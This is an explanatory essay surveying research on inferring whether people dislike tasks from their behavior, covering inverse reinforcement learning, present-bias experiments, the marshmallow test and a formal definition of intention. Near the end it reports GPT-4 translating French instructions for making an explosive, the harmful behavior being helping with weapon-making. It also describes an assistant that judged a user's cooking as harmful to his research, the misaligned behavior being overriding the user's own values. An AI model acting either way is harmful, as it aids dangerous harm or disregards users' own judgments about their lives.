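### Guessing where a Wikipedia player is going

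In the same paper, Cundy and Filan tested the algorithm on data from people playing Wikispeedia, an online game in which players start at one Wikipedia article and try to reach another by clicking links. Many players head for a page they know well, such as "United States" or "Europe", and continue from there. The researchers gave their model routines for reaching the pages that players visited most often, and the model fitted the data best with about 150 routines.

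They then gave the model the first few clicks of a game and had it pick the player's target from two pages, the real one and a random one equally far away. Adding routines raised average accuracy from 62% to 66%, where random guessing would score 50%. That was about as good as an earlier method that compared the pages' texts, but worse than the best model at the time, which used features designed by hand.

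The model assigns a reward of −1 to each click and +20 to reaching the target. People presumably play Wikispeedia because they enjoy it, so the negative reward for clicking is probably wrong for many of them. The model still predicts their targets, because that prediction depends mostly on which routes players find easy.

Cundy and Filan's procedure lists the sequences one by one, so its work can grow exponentially with the length of the record. If any stretch of a record might be a routine, any gap between two actions might be a boundary, so six actions can be divided in 32 ways, 20 in 524,288 ways, and 100 in about $6 \times 10^{29}$ ways. When the routines are known, a standard shortcut avoids most of this work by keeping one running total for each point in the record, which is possible because the driver's next choice depends only on where he is.

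Inference is harder when the observer doesn't know the person's routines. The taxi experiment was feasible because there are fewer than 700 sets of up to three routines from 16 destinations, but the number of ways to choose 150 pages from 1,000 has more than 180 digits. Cundy and Filan considered discarding improbable sequences early, but warned that an observer with a poor model of the person might then discard the true one.

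### Detours as evidence of a subgoal

A detour may also mean that the person had something to fetch. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum, 2015) studies this with a simulated warehouse. Workers collect one to three items from a hidden list and deliver them to one of three destinations. They may pick up extra items only if doing so adds no steps. Passing a shelf is therefore weak evidence that its item is on the list, while a detour to the shelf is strong evidence.

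Twenty-nine adults each looked at 22 jobs, with eight paths per job, and judged how many lists there were and what was on them. The researchers' model calculates how likely an efficient worker with each possible list would be to take the observed paths, and gives more weight to explanations in which a few lists account for many paths. Its answers correlated with people's at 0.973, compared with only 0.644 for a version that analyzed each path separately. Even when no path included a detour, both people and the model could often infer the list from which items workers passed too often for coincidence.

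Nakahashi and his coauthors then simulated a helper who watches a worker set off, guesses an item on the worker's list and fetches it. After seeing only a few earlier paths, the helper did almost as well as one who knew the lists. The simulated worker loses 2 points for every step and gains 100 for every completed delivery, so saving steps always makes the worker better off. The model doesn't include workers who enjoy walking between the shelves, who would need a different helper.

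The taxi driver and the warehouse worker can take the same detour for different reasons. The driver takes it because he simplifies his planning, and the worker because the job requires it. Someone else might take it because the road is pretty. Nakahashi and colleagues' model can't represent a preference for a pretty road, and Cundy and Filan's taxi model can't represent an unseen errand, so each would attribute a detour taken for that reason to something else.

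### Rewards for intermediate steps

Some programs assign a reward to each part of a plan, but these rewards don't necessarily show how anyone feels about that part. *HIRL* (Krishnan, Garg and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for teaching robots tasks whose payoff comes late. In parallel parking, for example, a car pulls up and then backs in, but a bad first move may not be apparent until the car misses the space. The method looks for points where the pattern of motion changes in the same way across several demonstrations and treats these points as subgoals. It then learns a separate reward for each stretch and tracks which subgoals the car has reached, so that the car can't collect the rewards in the wrong order.

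A simulated car needed 32% fewer steps to learn to park successfully 80% of the time with HIRL's rewards than with rewards from a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning. When the car couldn't sense its own speed, it reached 80% only with HIRL's rewards.

A positive reward for pulling up doesn't mean that the demonstrator enjoyed pulling up. In HIRL, the true reward is whether the task succeeds, and the local rewards are there to speed up learning. Krishnan and colleagues compare this to surgical stitching, where the ultimate goal is a small scar but a learner does better by aiming for even stitches. As with the student's lessons and exam, moving reward to earlier steps can leave the best behavior unchanged.

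### The key and the barrier

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) adapts experiments with infants into a cleaner test of whether a program can distinguish means from ends. The test shows the program eight short videos in which a simple shape fetches a key and puts it in a lock. This removes a green barrier, and the shape then moves to an object. The program must then judge which of two new videos is more surprising.

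In some tests the barrier is missing or doesn't block anything, and the surprising video is the one in which the shape fetches the key anyway. In the hardest version, the shape goes to the key in both videos, but the barrier blocks the object in only one. A program has to connect the key with the barrier to get this right.

Three neural networks scored about 99% when there was no barrier, but between 47% and 63% (chance is 50%) when the answer depended on whether a barrier blocked the object. They had learned to predict that the shape would go straight to the object, which works when nothing is in the way. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that the training videos may partly explain this, because the barrier in them enclosed the shape instead of the object.

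A year later, Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022) nearly solved the test with a structured model, described in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*. They assumed that shapes prefer certain objects and plan efficient routes to them. They also gave the model the rules of the simulated world, including what keys do. The model scored 98.5% on the key tests overall and 99.7% on the version with the blocking barrier.

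The benchmark comes close to the test needed to identify drudgery, since it checks what happens to a step when its payoff disappears. But it always treats a shape that fetches a useless key as the surprising case, although the keen bookkeeper behaves in the same way. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model, every action carries a fixed penalty, so the model could represent a shape that likes fetching keys only as inefficient.

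Even the expected behavior, skipping the key when the way is clear, is weak evidence of dislike. It shows that the shape would rather reach its object sooner. Similarly, a child who walks past a playground on the way to a birthday party may like playgrounds very much.

### Recorded routines and known rewards

More recent work avoids some of these difficulties by giving the program information that earlier methods had to infer. In *SPLASH!*, Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) recorded people's routines directly. In a simulated game of capture-the-flag between teams of two boats, a human player pressed keys for "attack", "guard", "retreat" and four other routines, and ready-made programs did the steering. The researchers trained one program to imitate the player's choice of routines and another to imitate the low-level steering, using the same 50 games for both. Against a standard computer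 opponent, the first won 99 games out of 100 and the second won two.

On the Charles River in Boston, where the current pushed some boats out of bounds, the winning copy had one win, one loss and one tie. SPLASH also learns a reward function by comparing better games with worse ones. It produces the worse games by adding random errors to the copied strategy, and it discards any comparison that contradicts the score. The resulting rewards are much better than an earlier method's at tracking who is winning. They don't show whether the player found guarding the flag tedious, which Crowley and colleagues weren't trying to find out.

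The same behavior can result from many combinations of wants and planning. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by training a network to predict rewards from behavior, using examples where the rewards are already known. The method doesn't need to assume that people plan well, or even that they are attempting the task. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm only gestured toward the place where it should have put an object. Using the rewards inferred from these gestures, a robot learned to pick up the object and scored 0.822, on a scale where 1 means reaching the goal. Training on the true rewards gave 0.903, and methods that imitated the gestures scored zero or less.

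This approach could in principle learn to recognize reluctance. If bookkeepers who dislike their work take longer breaks, a network trained on enough bookkeepers would learn this pattern without anyone pointing it out. But the training data must include how much each bookkeeper likes the work. In the experiments, the simulator supplied the rewards, and Schwarzer and colleagues leave it to future work to estimate them from sources such as people's stated preferences or facial expressions. The people in the training examples must also behave the same way as the people the program is later applied to.

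Labels don't help when the behavior is identical. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and with enough data, the method's estimate approaches the probability-weighted average of the reward functions that could explain the behavior. Suppose half the bookkeepers in the training data are reluctant, valuing the hour at −2 and the accounts at 5, and half are keen, valuing the hour at +2 and the accounts at 1. If their diaries look the same, the method will estimate the hour at 0 and the accounts at 3. These estimates add up to the correct total of 3, but they match neither group's values.

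### Language models that read activity logs

Language models have made it practical to infer goals from ordinary computer use without listing the possible goals in advance. Some systems mainly describe what people are doing. *Abstracting Cross-Domain Action Sequences into Interpretable Workflows* (2026) presents a system that turns raw click logs into descriptions of higher-level activities. *cotomi Act* (2026) describes one that records a worker's browsing, summarizes it into tasks and timelines, and learns to automate the work. A good summary of the keen bookkeeper's evening would list the accounts as a task without indicating that she enjoys doing them, so an assistant relying on it would have no reason not to finish them for her.

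Other systems try to infer why a person is doing something. Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues built Tempo (*What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, 2026), which takes screenshots for a week and has a language model organize them into four levels. Clicks and keystrokes make up actions, actions make up activities, and activities serve "strivings", which are long-term pursuits such as staying close to one's family while living abroad. Users describe their circumstances at the start and can correct the result.

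Fourteen people rated the strivings that Tempo inferred for them. They judged 80% accurate, compared with 79% for a version with no hierarchy and no information from the user. The hierarchy made more difference when participants rated whether a whole set of strivings reflected what mattered to them and not just what they did. On a scale from −3 to +3, the version without the hierarchy averaged 0.07. Adding the hierarchy raised this to 0.79, and the full system, which also used people's descriptions of themselves, averaged 0.57. So the hierarchy seems to help Tempo infer motives, though the sample is small and the average rating was still only slightly positive.

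These ratings may also be too generous. Some participants accepted flattering descriptions without checking the evidence, and Sapkota and colleagues mention people's tendency to see themselves in vague personality descriptions. Others changed their behavior because Tempo was monitoring them. One worked harder than usual, and another blocked WhatsApp for the week.

In one error that bears directly on drudgery, Tempo classified the first author's messages about ethics paperwork and coordinating a paper as community engagement, and linked them to a wish for professional visibility. The messages were administrative work, and an assistant relying on Tempo might have suggested more of it. Sapkota and colleagues conclude that more data or a better model can't always determine why someone does something, so they let the user overrule the program.

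In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) look for motives by letting one observation support several explanations. Doing a lot of small administrative tasks might suggest overcommitment if the person also volunteers for extra duties, or procrastination if they also neglect their priorities. The program draws conclusions about each day, then combines them across days. Nine participants rated these conclusions more revealing of who they are than an earlier system's (1.17 against −0.37 on the same kind of scale). They rated them somewhat less accurate (1.30 against 1.72), though this difference could be due to chance.

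Zhao and colleagues also built an assistant called Dawn that uses these conclusions to propose help. Twelve other participants rated its proposals better at meeting their underlying needs than those of an assistant that knew only about the task (4.60 versus 3.84 on a scale from 1 to 7). They found both equally useful in the moment. The researchers had in mind cases such as a student who wants to learn a subject but has a chatbot do her homework. An assistant that considers only the task would do the homework for her.

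But looking for a larger goal can make a program undervalue whatever doesn't serve it. Dawn inferred that one participant's cooking with friends conflicted harmfully with his research. He agreed that the two competed for his time but not that this was bad. Screenshots make this error more likely because they record a lot of research and very little cooking.

### Whether a step in a plan is a chore

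All these programs look for steps that serve a goal, but correctly identifying such a step doesn't always establish that the person takes it for the sake of the goal. Someone who cycles to work might cycle just as far on her day off. The warehouse model handles a simple version of this problem by allowing for items that workers pick up only because they are passing. For the cyclist, the observer needs to know whether she still rides when she doesn't need to get anywhere, just as the benchmark checks whether the shape still goes for the key.

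If she stops riding when she works from home, the ride was probably instrumental, though it might still have been pleasant, like the child's playground. An observer needs evidence that she would rather not ride before calling it drudgery, and details about where the ride leads can't provide that evidence.

A person's words can help show whether she dislikes a task, depending on what they describe. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) showed 120 people animations of a human and a robot working together to reach one of four gems. Half of the viewers also read an instruction, such as a request to unlock the blue door. The instruction helped them identify the right gem sooner and with less uncertainty, and a model that combined actions with instructions correlated at 0.96 with their judgments. But the request conveys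 the human's plan, not her reason for it. She may have asked because she dislikes unlocking doors or because the robot was closer to the key. If she added that she hates unlocking doors, that would resolve the ambiguity.

If the person makes no such remark, an observer can offer them the result without the work. Suppose someone offers each bookkeeper finished accounts, identical to her own, and she has no particular plans for the free hour. The reluctant bookkeeper should accept, and even pay up to 2 for the service. The keen one should refuse unless she receives at least 2. Varying the price would therefore reveal whether each of them likes or dislikes the work, and how much. The assumption about the free hour matters because a bookkeeper who likes her ledgers but prefers the cinema might also accept the offer.

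When nobody else can do a step, the offer has to take another form. A physiotherapy patient has to do her own knee bends, but her therapist might offer an equally effective treatment that doesn't involve them. If she accepts even though she has no better use for the time, she was putting up with the exercises for the sake of her knee.

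## When people do unpleasant work, and how long they wait

An observer often can't offer people a way around their work, but can usually see when they do it. If one student finishes a dull report two weeks early and another starts it the night before, they may differ only in how much extra weight they give to the present, so the observer can't safely conclude that the first likes the work more or cares more about the grade.

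Economists usually describe this present bias with a single number, $\beta$. If $u_0$ is the value of what a person experiences today, $u_1$ the value of what she experiences tomorrow, and so on, then a whole plan is worth this much to her today:

$$U = u_0 + \beta\left(\delta u_1 + \delta^2 u_2 + \delta^3 u_3 + \dots\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is the ordinary discount factor, and $\beta$ shrinks everything after today by the same proportion. A person whose $\beta$ is 1 has no present bias and sticks to her plans unless something changes. If $\beta$ is below 1, unpleasant work with a later payoff looks better when it is due tomorrow than when it is due today, because $\beta$ then shrinks the unpleasantness as well as the payoff.

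### A chore planned for tomorrow

Suppose a woman has until Wednesday to send in a form for a refund. Filling it in is worth −4 to her whichever day she does it. The refund comes later and is worth 20 if she sends the form on Monday, 17 on Tuesday and 14 on Wednesday. Her $\beta$ is 0.5, and $\delta$ is 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Day she sends the form | Worth to her on Monday | Worth to her on Tuesday | Worth to her on Wednesday |
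|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | −4 + 0.5 × 20 = 6 | | |
| Tuesday | 0.5 × (−4 + 17) = 6.5 | −4 + 0.5 × 17 = 4.5 | |
| Wednesday | 0.5 × (−4 + 14) = 5 | 0.5 × (−4 + 14) = 5 | −4 + 0.5 × 14 = 3 |

On Monday, her best plan is to send the form on Tuesday. But on Tuesday, waiting until Wednesday is worth 5 and sending it now is worth only 4.5, so she puts it off. On Wednesday she sends it, because 3 is better than nothing. She ends up with the option she ranked last on Monday.

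Economists call her naive, meaning that she doesn't foresee her own change of mind. A sophisticated person with the same values and the same $\beta$ knows on Monday that she wouldn't keep to a plan for Tuesday. Her real choice is between 6 for Monday and 5 for Wednesday, so she fills in the form at once. The two women have the same values, like the three people considering a gym membership, but the sophisticated one finishes on the first day and the naive one on the last.

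O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, analyzed this difference for activities that a person does exactly once. When the unpleasant part is immediate, people who foresee their own present bias procrastinate less than naive people do, and a small bias can severely harm only naive people. When the reward is immediate, as with a bottle of wine that would improve with age, naive people act too soon, and foresight makes this worse because someone who expects to give in tomorrow has less reason to hold out today.

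A person who foresees her own later choices also wants commitment, meaning a way to restrict them. On Monday, the sophisticated woman would give up as much as 0.5 to be held to doing the task on Tuesday, while the naive woman would give up nothing because she thinks she will do it then anyway.

### Seven weeks of Greek letters and Tetris

Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger tested these predictions with real work in *Working Over Time* (2013, final version 2015). They recruited 102 people at the University of California, Berkeley, for seven weeks. One job was to transcribe rows of blurry, meaningless Greek letters by clicking on a screen keyboard, and the other was to complete four rows at a time in Tetris. Each task took a little under a minute. Everyone who finished the study received $100 in the last week, however they had scheduled the work, so their choices reflected when they wanted to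 work rather than how much they wanted to earn.

In week 1, participants divided each job between weeks 2 and 3, with up to 50 tasks in the earlier week. They did this at five exchange rates, so postponing could make the total workload smaller or larger. In week 2, with the work now due that day, they made the same choices again. The researchers drew one of the choices at random and held the participant to it. Everyone had to do ten tasks of each job every week before choosing, so they knew what the work was like and had to log in whatever they chose.

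The main analysis covers 80 people. They assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to week 2 when choosing in advance, but 24.1, or about 9% fewer, when choosing on the day. The estimated $\beta$ was 0.90 for the Greek letters, 0.88 for Tetris and 0.89 for the two together.

The same people also divided $20 between earlier and later dates. For money, $\beta$ was 0.97, or 0.99 when the researchers used only choices with a three-week delay. One likely reason for the difference is that people can save or borrow money, so they need not enjoy it on the day they receive it, whereas they can't store up an hour of transcription. Individuals' estimates for work and for money were almost uncorrelated, so a person's patience with money is a poor predictor of how she will handle her chores. In a later three-day experiment by Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues, people chose 14% fewer tasks for the same day than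 for a future day, which gave a $\beta$ between 0.70 and 0.79, but on average they showed no present bias over money.

Present bias leads people to put off unpleasant things and bring pleasant ones forward, so when people cut back on a task on the day, it suggests that they found it worse than whatever else they could have been doing. People cut back on Tetris about as much as on Greek letters, although many people play Tetris for fun. Having to play on a fixed date is evidently different from playing whenever one likes. A few participants, however, often preferred doing more tasks sooner to doing fewer later, and Augenblick and colleagues suggest that they may have enjoyed the work.

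### Asking to be bound

In week 4, participants made a new set of advance choices and could decide how binding these would be. The advance choices had a 90% chance of counting with commitment and a 10% chance without it. When both options cost the same, 47 of the 80 participants chose commitment. Those 47 had earlier cut an average of 3.6 tasks when the day came, compared with 0.9 for those who preferred flexibility. Their $\beta$ was 0.84, compared with 0.97 for the group that preferred flexibility.

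The link matters because people can cut back on the day for reasons other than present bias, such as running out of time or finding the work harder than they expected. Participants typically made their choices about eight hours before the midnight deadline, so a shortage of time is unlikely. Someone who was just unsure how next week would go would want flexibility, and so should have turned the commitment down.

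When someone postpones a task and then asks to be bound to it, this suggests that she wants the result and expects to be reluctant when the time comes. Postponing alone also fits someone who doesn't care about the result, but such a person has no reason to bind herself. Neither does someone who would rather do the task than anything else that day. The combination doesn't quite prove that the activity value is below zero, because a bookkeeper who likes her ledgers but prefers the cinema might also want someone to keep her at her desk.

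The evidence is weaker when participants had to pay for their choice. Only 9% paid 25 cents for commitment, and 10% paid the same amount for flexibility. Augenblick and colleagues hesitate to read much into this, because their procedure may not have suited such fine distinctions and they don't know how much the freedom to reschedule a few minutes of work should be worth. But since so few participants paid to commit themselves, an observer who relies on such payments will miss most people who dislike their work.

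### What people expect of themselves

Many people don't ask for commitment because they don't think they need it. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, had 100 participants choose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, immediately and on later dates. Participants also predicted what they would choose when the day came. Participants chose 10% to 12% fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which gave a $\beta$ of 0.83. In one version of the paper, the individual estimates imply that people understood only 9% to 18% of their own bias. Someone with a true $\beta$ of 0.83 would predict her choices as if her $\beta$ were about 0.97 or 0.98.

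People predict others' behavior more accurately than their own. In a classroom survey reported in a 2016 draft of Fedyk's *Asymmetric Naïveté*, students were overconfident about how early they would hand in an assignment but made better predictions about their classmates. An online experiment in the published version estimated participants' actual $\beta$ at 0.82, while their predictions implied a $\beta$ of 0.87 for other people and 1.03 for themselves. Participants with a larger gap between these two predictions also tended to be more optimistic about their own enjoyment of the task and available time than about other people's. So a person's prediction that she won't mind the work tomorrow is weak evidence of how she will feel about it then.

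People showed more self-knowledge in other experiments. Cerrone and colleagues' participants predicted that they would choose 10% fewer tasks on the day and actually chose 14% fewer. About three quarters of them anticipated the direction of their bias. It is hard to say which result is more typical, because this study lasted three days and Augenblick and Rabin's lasted seven weeks, and the two used different methods to estimate self-knowledge.

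Optimism about time can also cause procrastination by itself. Someone who always expects to be less busy next week will put off tasks whether or not she dislikes them, and will see no need to commit herself in advance. Breig, Gibson and Shrader distinguished this optimism from present bias by looking at how people responded to information about their own past choices. They rejected the hypothesis that present bias alone caused people's changes of plan, and their results were consistent with optimism.

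### When the choice is certain to count

In most of these experiments, any one choice has only a small chance of being carried out. *Temptation* (Reddinger, 2025) tested whether this hides some of the bias. Workers divided 360 small counting tasks between two Wednesdays, choosing once on the Monday before and again on the first Wednesday. In the usual design, where each choice had a 10% chance of being carried out, the estimated $\beta$ was 0.895. When workers knew that the choice they made that day was certain to be carried out, it was 0.281.

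The size of this effect is uncertain. In a draft from a year earlier, Reddinger (2024) reported 0.581 for the certain choice and 1.009 for the usual design. Both drafts report a much stronger bias when the choice is certain, but their estimates of its strength differ considerably.

This could matter a good deal outside the laboratory, where a decision to do the dishes now usually does count. Suppose a person declines a chore that is worth −4 to her and has a payoff tomorrow. An observer who assumes a $\beta$ of 0.895 will conclude that the payoff is worth less than about 4.5 to her. With a $\beta$ of 0.281, the payoff could be worth as much as 14.

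### Finishing early

Some people do the opposite and finish unpleasant work as soon as they can. Freeman and Laughren gave people the same kind of Greek transcription, with a fixed payment for completing a batch within the week. Each day, participants decided whether to do the whole batch that day. The researchers focused on 52 people whose choices they could follow for at least two days. These people chose the earlier of two possible dates 78% of the time. Even when waiting would have meant fewer chores, they chose the earlier date 52% of the time.

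Fitting the usual formula to these choices gives a $\beta$ of 1.54, as if people cared more about the future than about the present. Freeman and Laughren doubt this explanation, because people doing the same kind of work in Augenblick and colleagues' Berkeley experiment tended to put it off. They find it more plausible that people have an urge to get started on tasks. Participants at Berkeley could satisfy that urge by doing a few tasks and leaving the rest for the following week, but here people had to do all the tasks at once or none.

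Dread is another possibility, since finishing a nasty job early ends the worry about it. Freeman and Laughren mention an experiment by Hardisty and Weber in which people were more inclined to eat a jelly bean immediately if it tasted bad than if it tasted good. An observer who took promptness as a sign of enjoyment would get these people's tastes backwards. (Dread has trouble explaining the Berkeley results, though, because it should have made those participants work early too.)

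Sending the refund form early is weak evidence about whether a person enjoys filling it in. The sophisticated woman sends it on Monday because she doesn't trust herself to do it on Tuesday. A woman who dislikes the form just as much but has no present bias also sends it on Monday, because the refund is largest then. So does a woman who enjoys forms and values filling one in at +4. An offer to fill in the form for them, like the offer of finished accounts to the bookkeepers, would distinguish the last woman from the other two.

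### Nine days for a tedious paper

Late finishing causes a more serious mistake, because it can make a person look indifferent to something she cares about. Steinhardt and Evans show this by simulating a person, Alice, who has nine days to write a somewhat tedious paper. Each day she either works, which lowers her utility by 1, or relaxes, which leaves it unchanged. Her reward for finishing shrinks very slightly with each day of delay. Alice waits until the ninth day to write the paper.

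Two programs try to infer from her behavior how much the finished paper is worth to her. The first assumes that she chooses rationally apart from random noise. A fully rational person would write the paper on day 1 or not at all, since waiting only reduces the reward. The second allows that she may be present-biased, using a hyperbolic rule in place of $\beta$.

After six days of watching Alice relax, the first program assigns a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort of writing it. As an illustration, suppose a program assigns Alice a 50% chance of starting on any given day if she cares about the paper, and a 5% chance if she doesn't. Six idle days then have a probability of 1.6% if she cares and 74% if she doesn't, which multiplies the odds that she doesn't care by 47. An assistant that drew this conclusion might drop the paper from her calendar three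 days before the deadline.

When Alice writes the paper on day 9, the first program attributes her whole record to very noisy choice rather than to her having cared all along. Its estimate of what the paper is worth to her returns roughly to where it was before day 1. The second program never assigns a high probability to her not caring, because a procrastinator who cares would also have been idle for the first six days. It does better because it avoids the mistaken assumption that Alice has no present bias.

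Even the second program doesn't show whether Alice dislikes writing. Steinhardt and Evans fixed the penalty for working at 1 in both programs, so each could infer only how much she valued the result. If Alice enjoyed writing but enjoyed relaxing even more, she might have left the same record.

Asking Alice about the payoff could help, but her answer may depend on when she is asked. Bönisch, König and colleagues repeatedly asked students in a large university course how much payoff they expected from studying. The average answer rose by about 20% as the exam approached and fell by about the same amount afterwards. They interpret this as a form of self-control, in which students believe more strongly in the payoff when they most need a reason to work.

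If Alice started earlier after somebody helped her get going, that wouldn't prove much either. Garg and Schooler (2026), in *Breaking Procrastination Down*, had 238 adults spend 15 minutes on a real task they had been putting off. People who first broke the task into small steps reported being more engaged than those who didn't. People who also got positive feedback after each step were more willing to continue and found the effort more rewarding. Ratings of how unpleasant the task was did not change. These are self-reports from a single short session, but they suggest that a person can work more readily on a task without disliking it any less.

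### How people explain a lapse

People watching someone like Alice often do allow for temptation. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) compared a program's inferences with people's, using maps of a small town where a person walks to lunch. On one map, he takes the shortest route toward a vegetarian café, but just before he gets there, he passes a donut store and goes in. On another, he takes a longer route to the café that avoids the store.

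The program tries many combinations of tastes, beliefs and degrees of present bias, and calculates how well each explains the walk. For the man who ends up with a donut, one good explanation is that he prefers the café overall but didn't foresee how tempting the donuts would be up close. This explanation requires him to like the café only somewhat more than the donut store. If he liked the café much more, he would have walked past the donuts, and if he liked it less, he would have had no reason to head for it.

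In the first experiment, 120 people knew that the walker had accurate information and had seen him choose the café twice before. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation when he got a donut, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation when he took a detour. In a second experiment, people had no such background and explained the walks in their own words. They mentioned mistaken beliefs, such as not knowing about a closer donut store, and plain preferences more often than temptation. The program also ranked these explanations above temptation, so people seem to infer a struggle with temptation mainly when they have other reasons to think the person wanted something else.

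In a third experiment, 50 people saw the man go to a donut store twice and take the long way to the café once. The program gave a probability of 59% that he preferred the café, and 54% of the people also thought he did. A program that didn't account for present bias inferred that he preferred donuts, the option he had chosen more often. The margin of error on the 54% is 7 points, so the result is compatible with an even split. Still, it shows that many people don't equate what someone chooses most often with what he values most. The experiment can't test whether they are right, because the man on the map has no real preferences. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgment.

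Present bias is only one way people fall short of perfect planning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which people look only a limited number of steps ahead, and further in some situations than in others. The model predicted the next action correctly 65% of the time in a simulated street crossing, compared with 55% for a standard model, and 72% of the time in a driving game, compared with 63%. Yet the rewards it inferred were consistent with those from the standard model, so a better account of how people plan can improve predictions without changing the conclusions about what they want.

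### Waiting for a second marshmallow

Waiting for a reward is a simple case of putting up with something for a payoff, because there is no work to enjoy or dislike. In the late 1960s, the psychologist Walter Mischel began testing preschool children at Stanford University. An experimenter showed a child two treats, promised the better one if the child waited for him to come back, and left the room. The child could call him back at any time but would then get only the lesser treat. Later versions often offered one marshmallow now or two later.

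Suppose each marshmallow is worth 1 to a child and the time spent waiting is worth −0.3. She believes that if she waits, she will get two marshmallows with probability $q$ and otherwise none. Choosing to wait is then worth $2q - 0.3$, compared with 1 for eating now, so she waits if $q$ is above 0.65. If she has a game to play and the time is worth +0.3, she waits if $q$ is above 0.35. A child who trusts the experimenter completely will wait in either case, so we can't tell from her choice whether she minded waiting.

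In *Attention in Delay of Gratification* (Mischel and Ebbesen, 1970), children waited about 11 minutes on average when both treats were out of sight but only about one minute when both were in view. The treats were the same, so the difference came from how hard the wait was. An observer who judged how much children wanted the better treat by how long they waited would wrongly conclude that hiding the treats made them want it much more.

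The test became famous for its follow-up results. Shoda, Mischel and Peake (1990) reported that children who had waited longer with the treats in view, and with no suggested way to distract themselves, later scored higher on college entrance exams. But this result came from only 35 children, all from a university nursery school. In *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test*, Watts, Duncan and Quan (2018) studied a larger and more varied group, concentrating on children whose mothers had no college degree. They found a link between waiting and school achievement at age 15 that was about half as strong as in the earlier work. It shrank by another two thirds when they accounted for family background, early abilities and the home environment. Much of what waiting seemed to predict may therefore reflect a child's circumstances more than a lasting trait of patience.

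Trust affects how long people wait, and experimenters can change it within minutes. In *Rational Snacking*, Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013) first promised 28 children better art supplies if they waited. The experimenter brought the supplies to half of them, but apologized to the other half that there were none. The same thing then happened with stickers. In the marshmallow test that followed, children who had received what the experimenter promised waited about 12 minutes on average, and the others about 3. The second group had learned to doubt the experimenter's promises, and nothing suggests that they liked marshmallows less or found waiting more unpleasant. Likewise, an employee who stops working late after two promised promotions did not come may still want the promotion, and dislike the extra hours, as much as before.

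## Experiments that remove the payoff or change the cost

An experimenter can change what an activity leads to, or how long it takes, and see what the person does next. Suppose an experimenter does this with the two bookkeepers. One values an hour of the work at +2 and the accounts at 1, while the other values the hour at −2 and the accounts at 5. An evening off is worth 0 to both. A third bookkeeper works purely from habit.

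| Change | Enjoys the work | Puts up with the work | Works from habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody needs the accounts any more | Continues (2 against 0) | Stops (−2 against 0) | Continues, at least at first |
| The same accounts arrive whether she works or not | Continues (3 against 1) | Stops (3 against 5) | Continues, at least at first |
| The same accounts take three hours instead of one | Continues (7 against 0) | Stops (−1 against 0) | Starts as usual, and may break off at the usual hour |

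Removing the payoff and providing it whether or not the person does the activity are equivalent tests in theory, because both leave only the value of the activity itself as a reason to continue. In practice, providing the payoff is usually the fairer test. A clerk who loves her work but lives on her wages would have to leave if the wages stopped, because she would need to earn them elsewhere, but she could stay if she received the same money without having to work.

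An observer learns little from lengthening the work unless the increase is large. The reluctant bookkeeper still works when the job takes two hours, because its net value to her is positive (−4 + 5 = 1). She gives up only when it takes more than two and a half hours.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

Giving the payoff away is also the idea behind a formal definition of intention. According to Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other action just as good. Alice waters her plants in order to make them grow if she would no longer want to water them once they were certain to grow anyway. For a bookkeeper who could rest instead, the condition is

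$$E[U \mid \text{work}] \le E[U \mid \text{rest, accounts guaranteed}]$$

where $E[U]$ is the total value she can expect. The reluctant bookkeeper meets it, since 3 is less than 5. The keen one doesn't, since 3 is more than 1.

The definition leaves out side effects. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, but he wouldn't if the insurer were going to pay him even without a fire.

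People often have several reasons for doing something. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. Each of these is worth 2 to her, and the donation costs her 3. If she is guaranteed the tax deduction whether or not she donates, the other two benefits are still worth 4, so she donates anyway. An observer who guaranteed only the deduction might conclude that she likes giving money away. Ward and colleagues deal with this by guaranteeing a set of outcomes, and they require the set to be as small as possible so that it excludes side effects, such as the charity's newsletter.

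The keen bookkeeper also has two reasons to work: she wants the finished accounts, and she enjoys bookkeeping. She can get that enjoyment only by doing the work, so she keeps doing it even when she could have the accounts without it.

An activity can meet the condition without being drudgery. If a bookkeeper is indifferent to the work and values the completed accounts at 3, she gets 3 whether she does the work or rests and has the accounts guaranteed. She works for the accounts, but the work isn't drudgery because she doesn't mind it.

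Ward and colleagues also offer a version that doesn't require knowing what the agent wants or believes. The observer fixes the outcome and checks whether the behavior changes. They apply it to earlier experiments with the video game CoinRun. Researchers had trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put a coin in front of the program, it still ran to the end of the level, so it hadn't been running there for the coin. Another program, trained with coins in many places, no longer headed for the end once the coin was in front of it.

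This version provably agrees with the original definition if the agent makes the best choice after every change and switches only when it gains by switching. A person acting from habit does neither. If the bookkeeper keeps working out of habit after her accounts are guaranteed, the test implies that she never worked for the accounts, although they may be why she formed the habit.

The guarantee may also change something besides the outcome. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, to translate French instructions for making an explosive. It did, but it refused when they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text so that the user would learn to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that naming the explosive may have made the model recognize what the text was, or weigh harm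 more heavily against helpfulness. An offer of free accounts could similarly go wrong if the keen bookkeeper took it as a hint that her work was poor.

### Free food and lottery prizes

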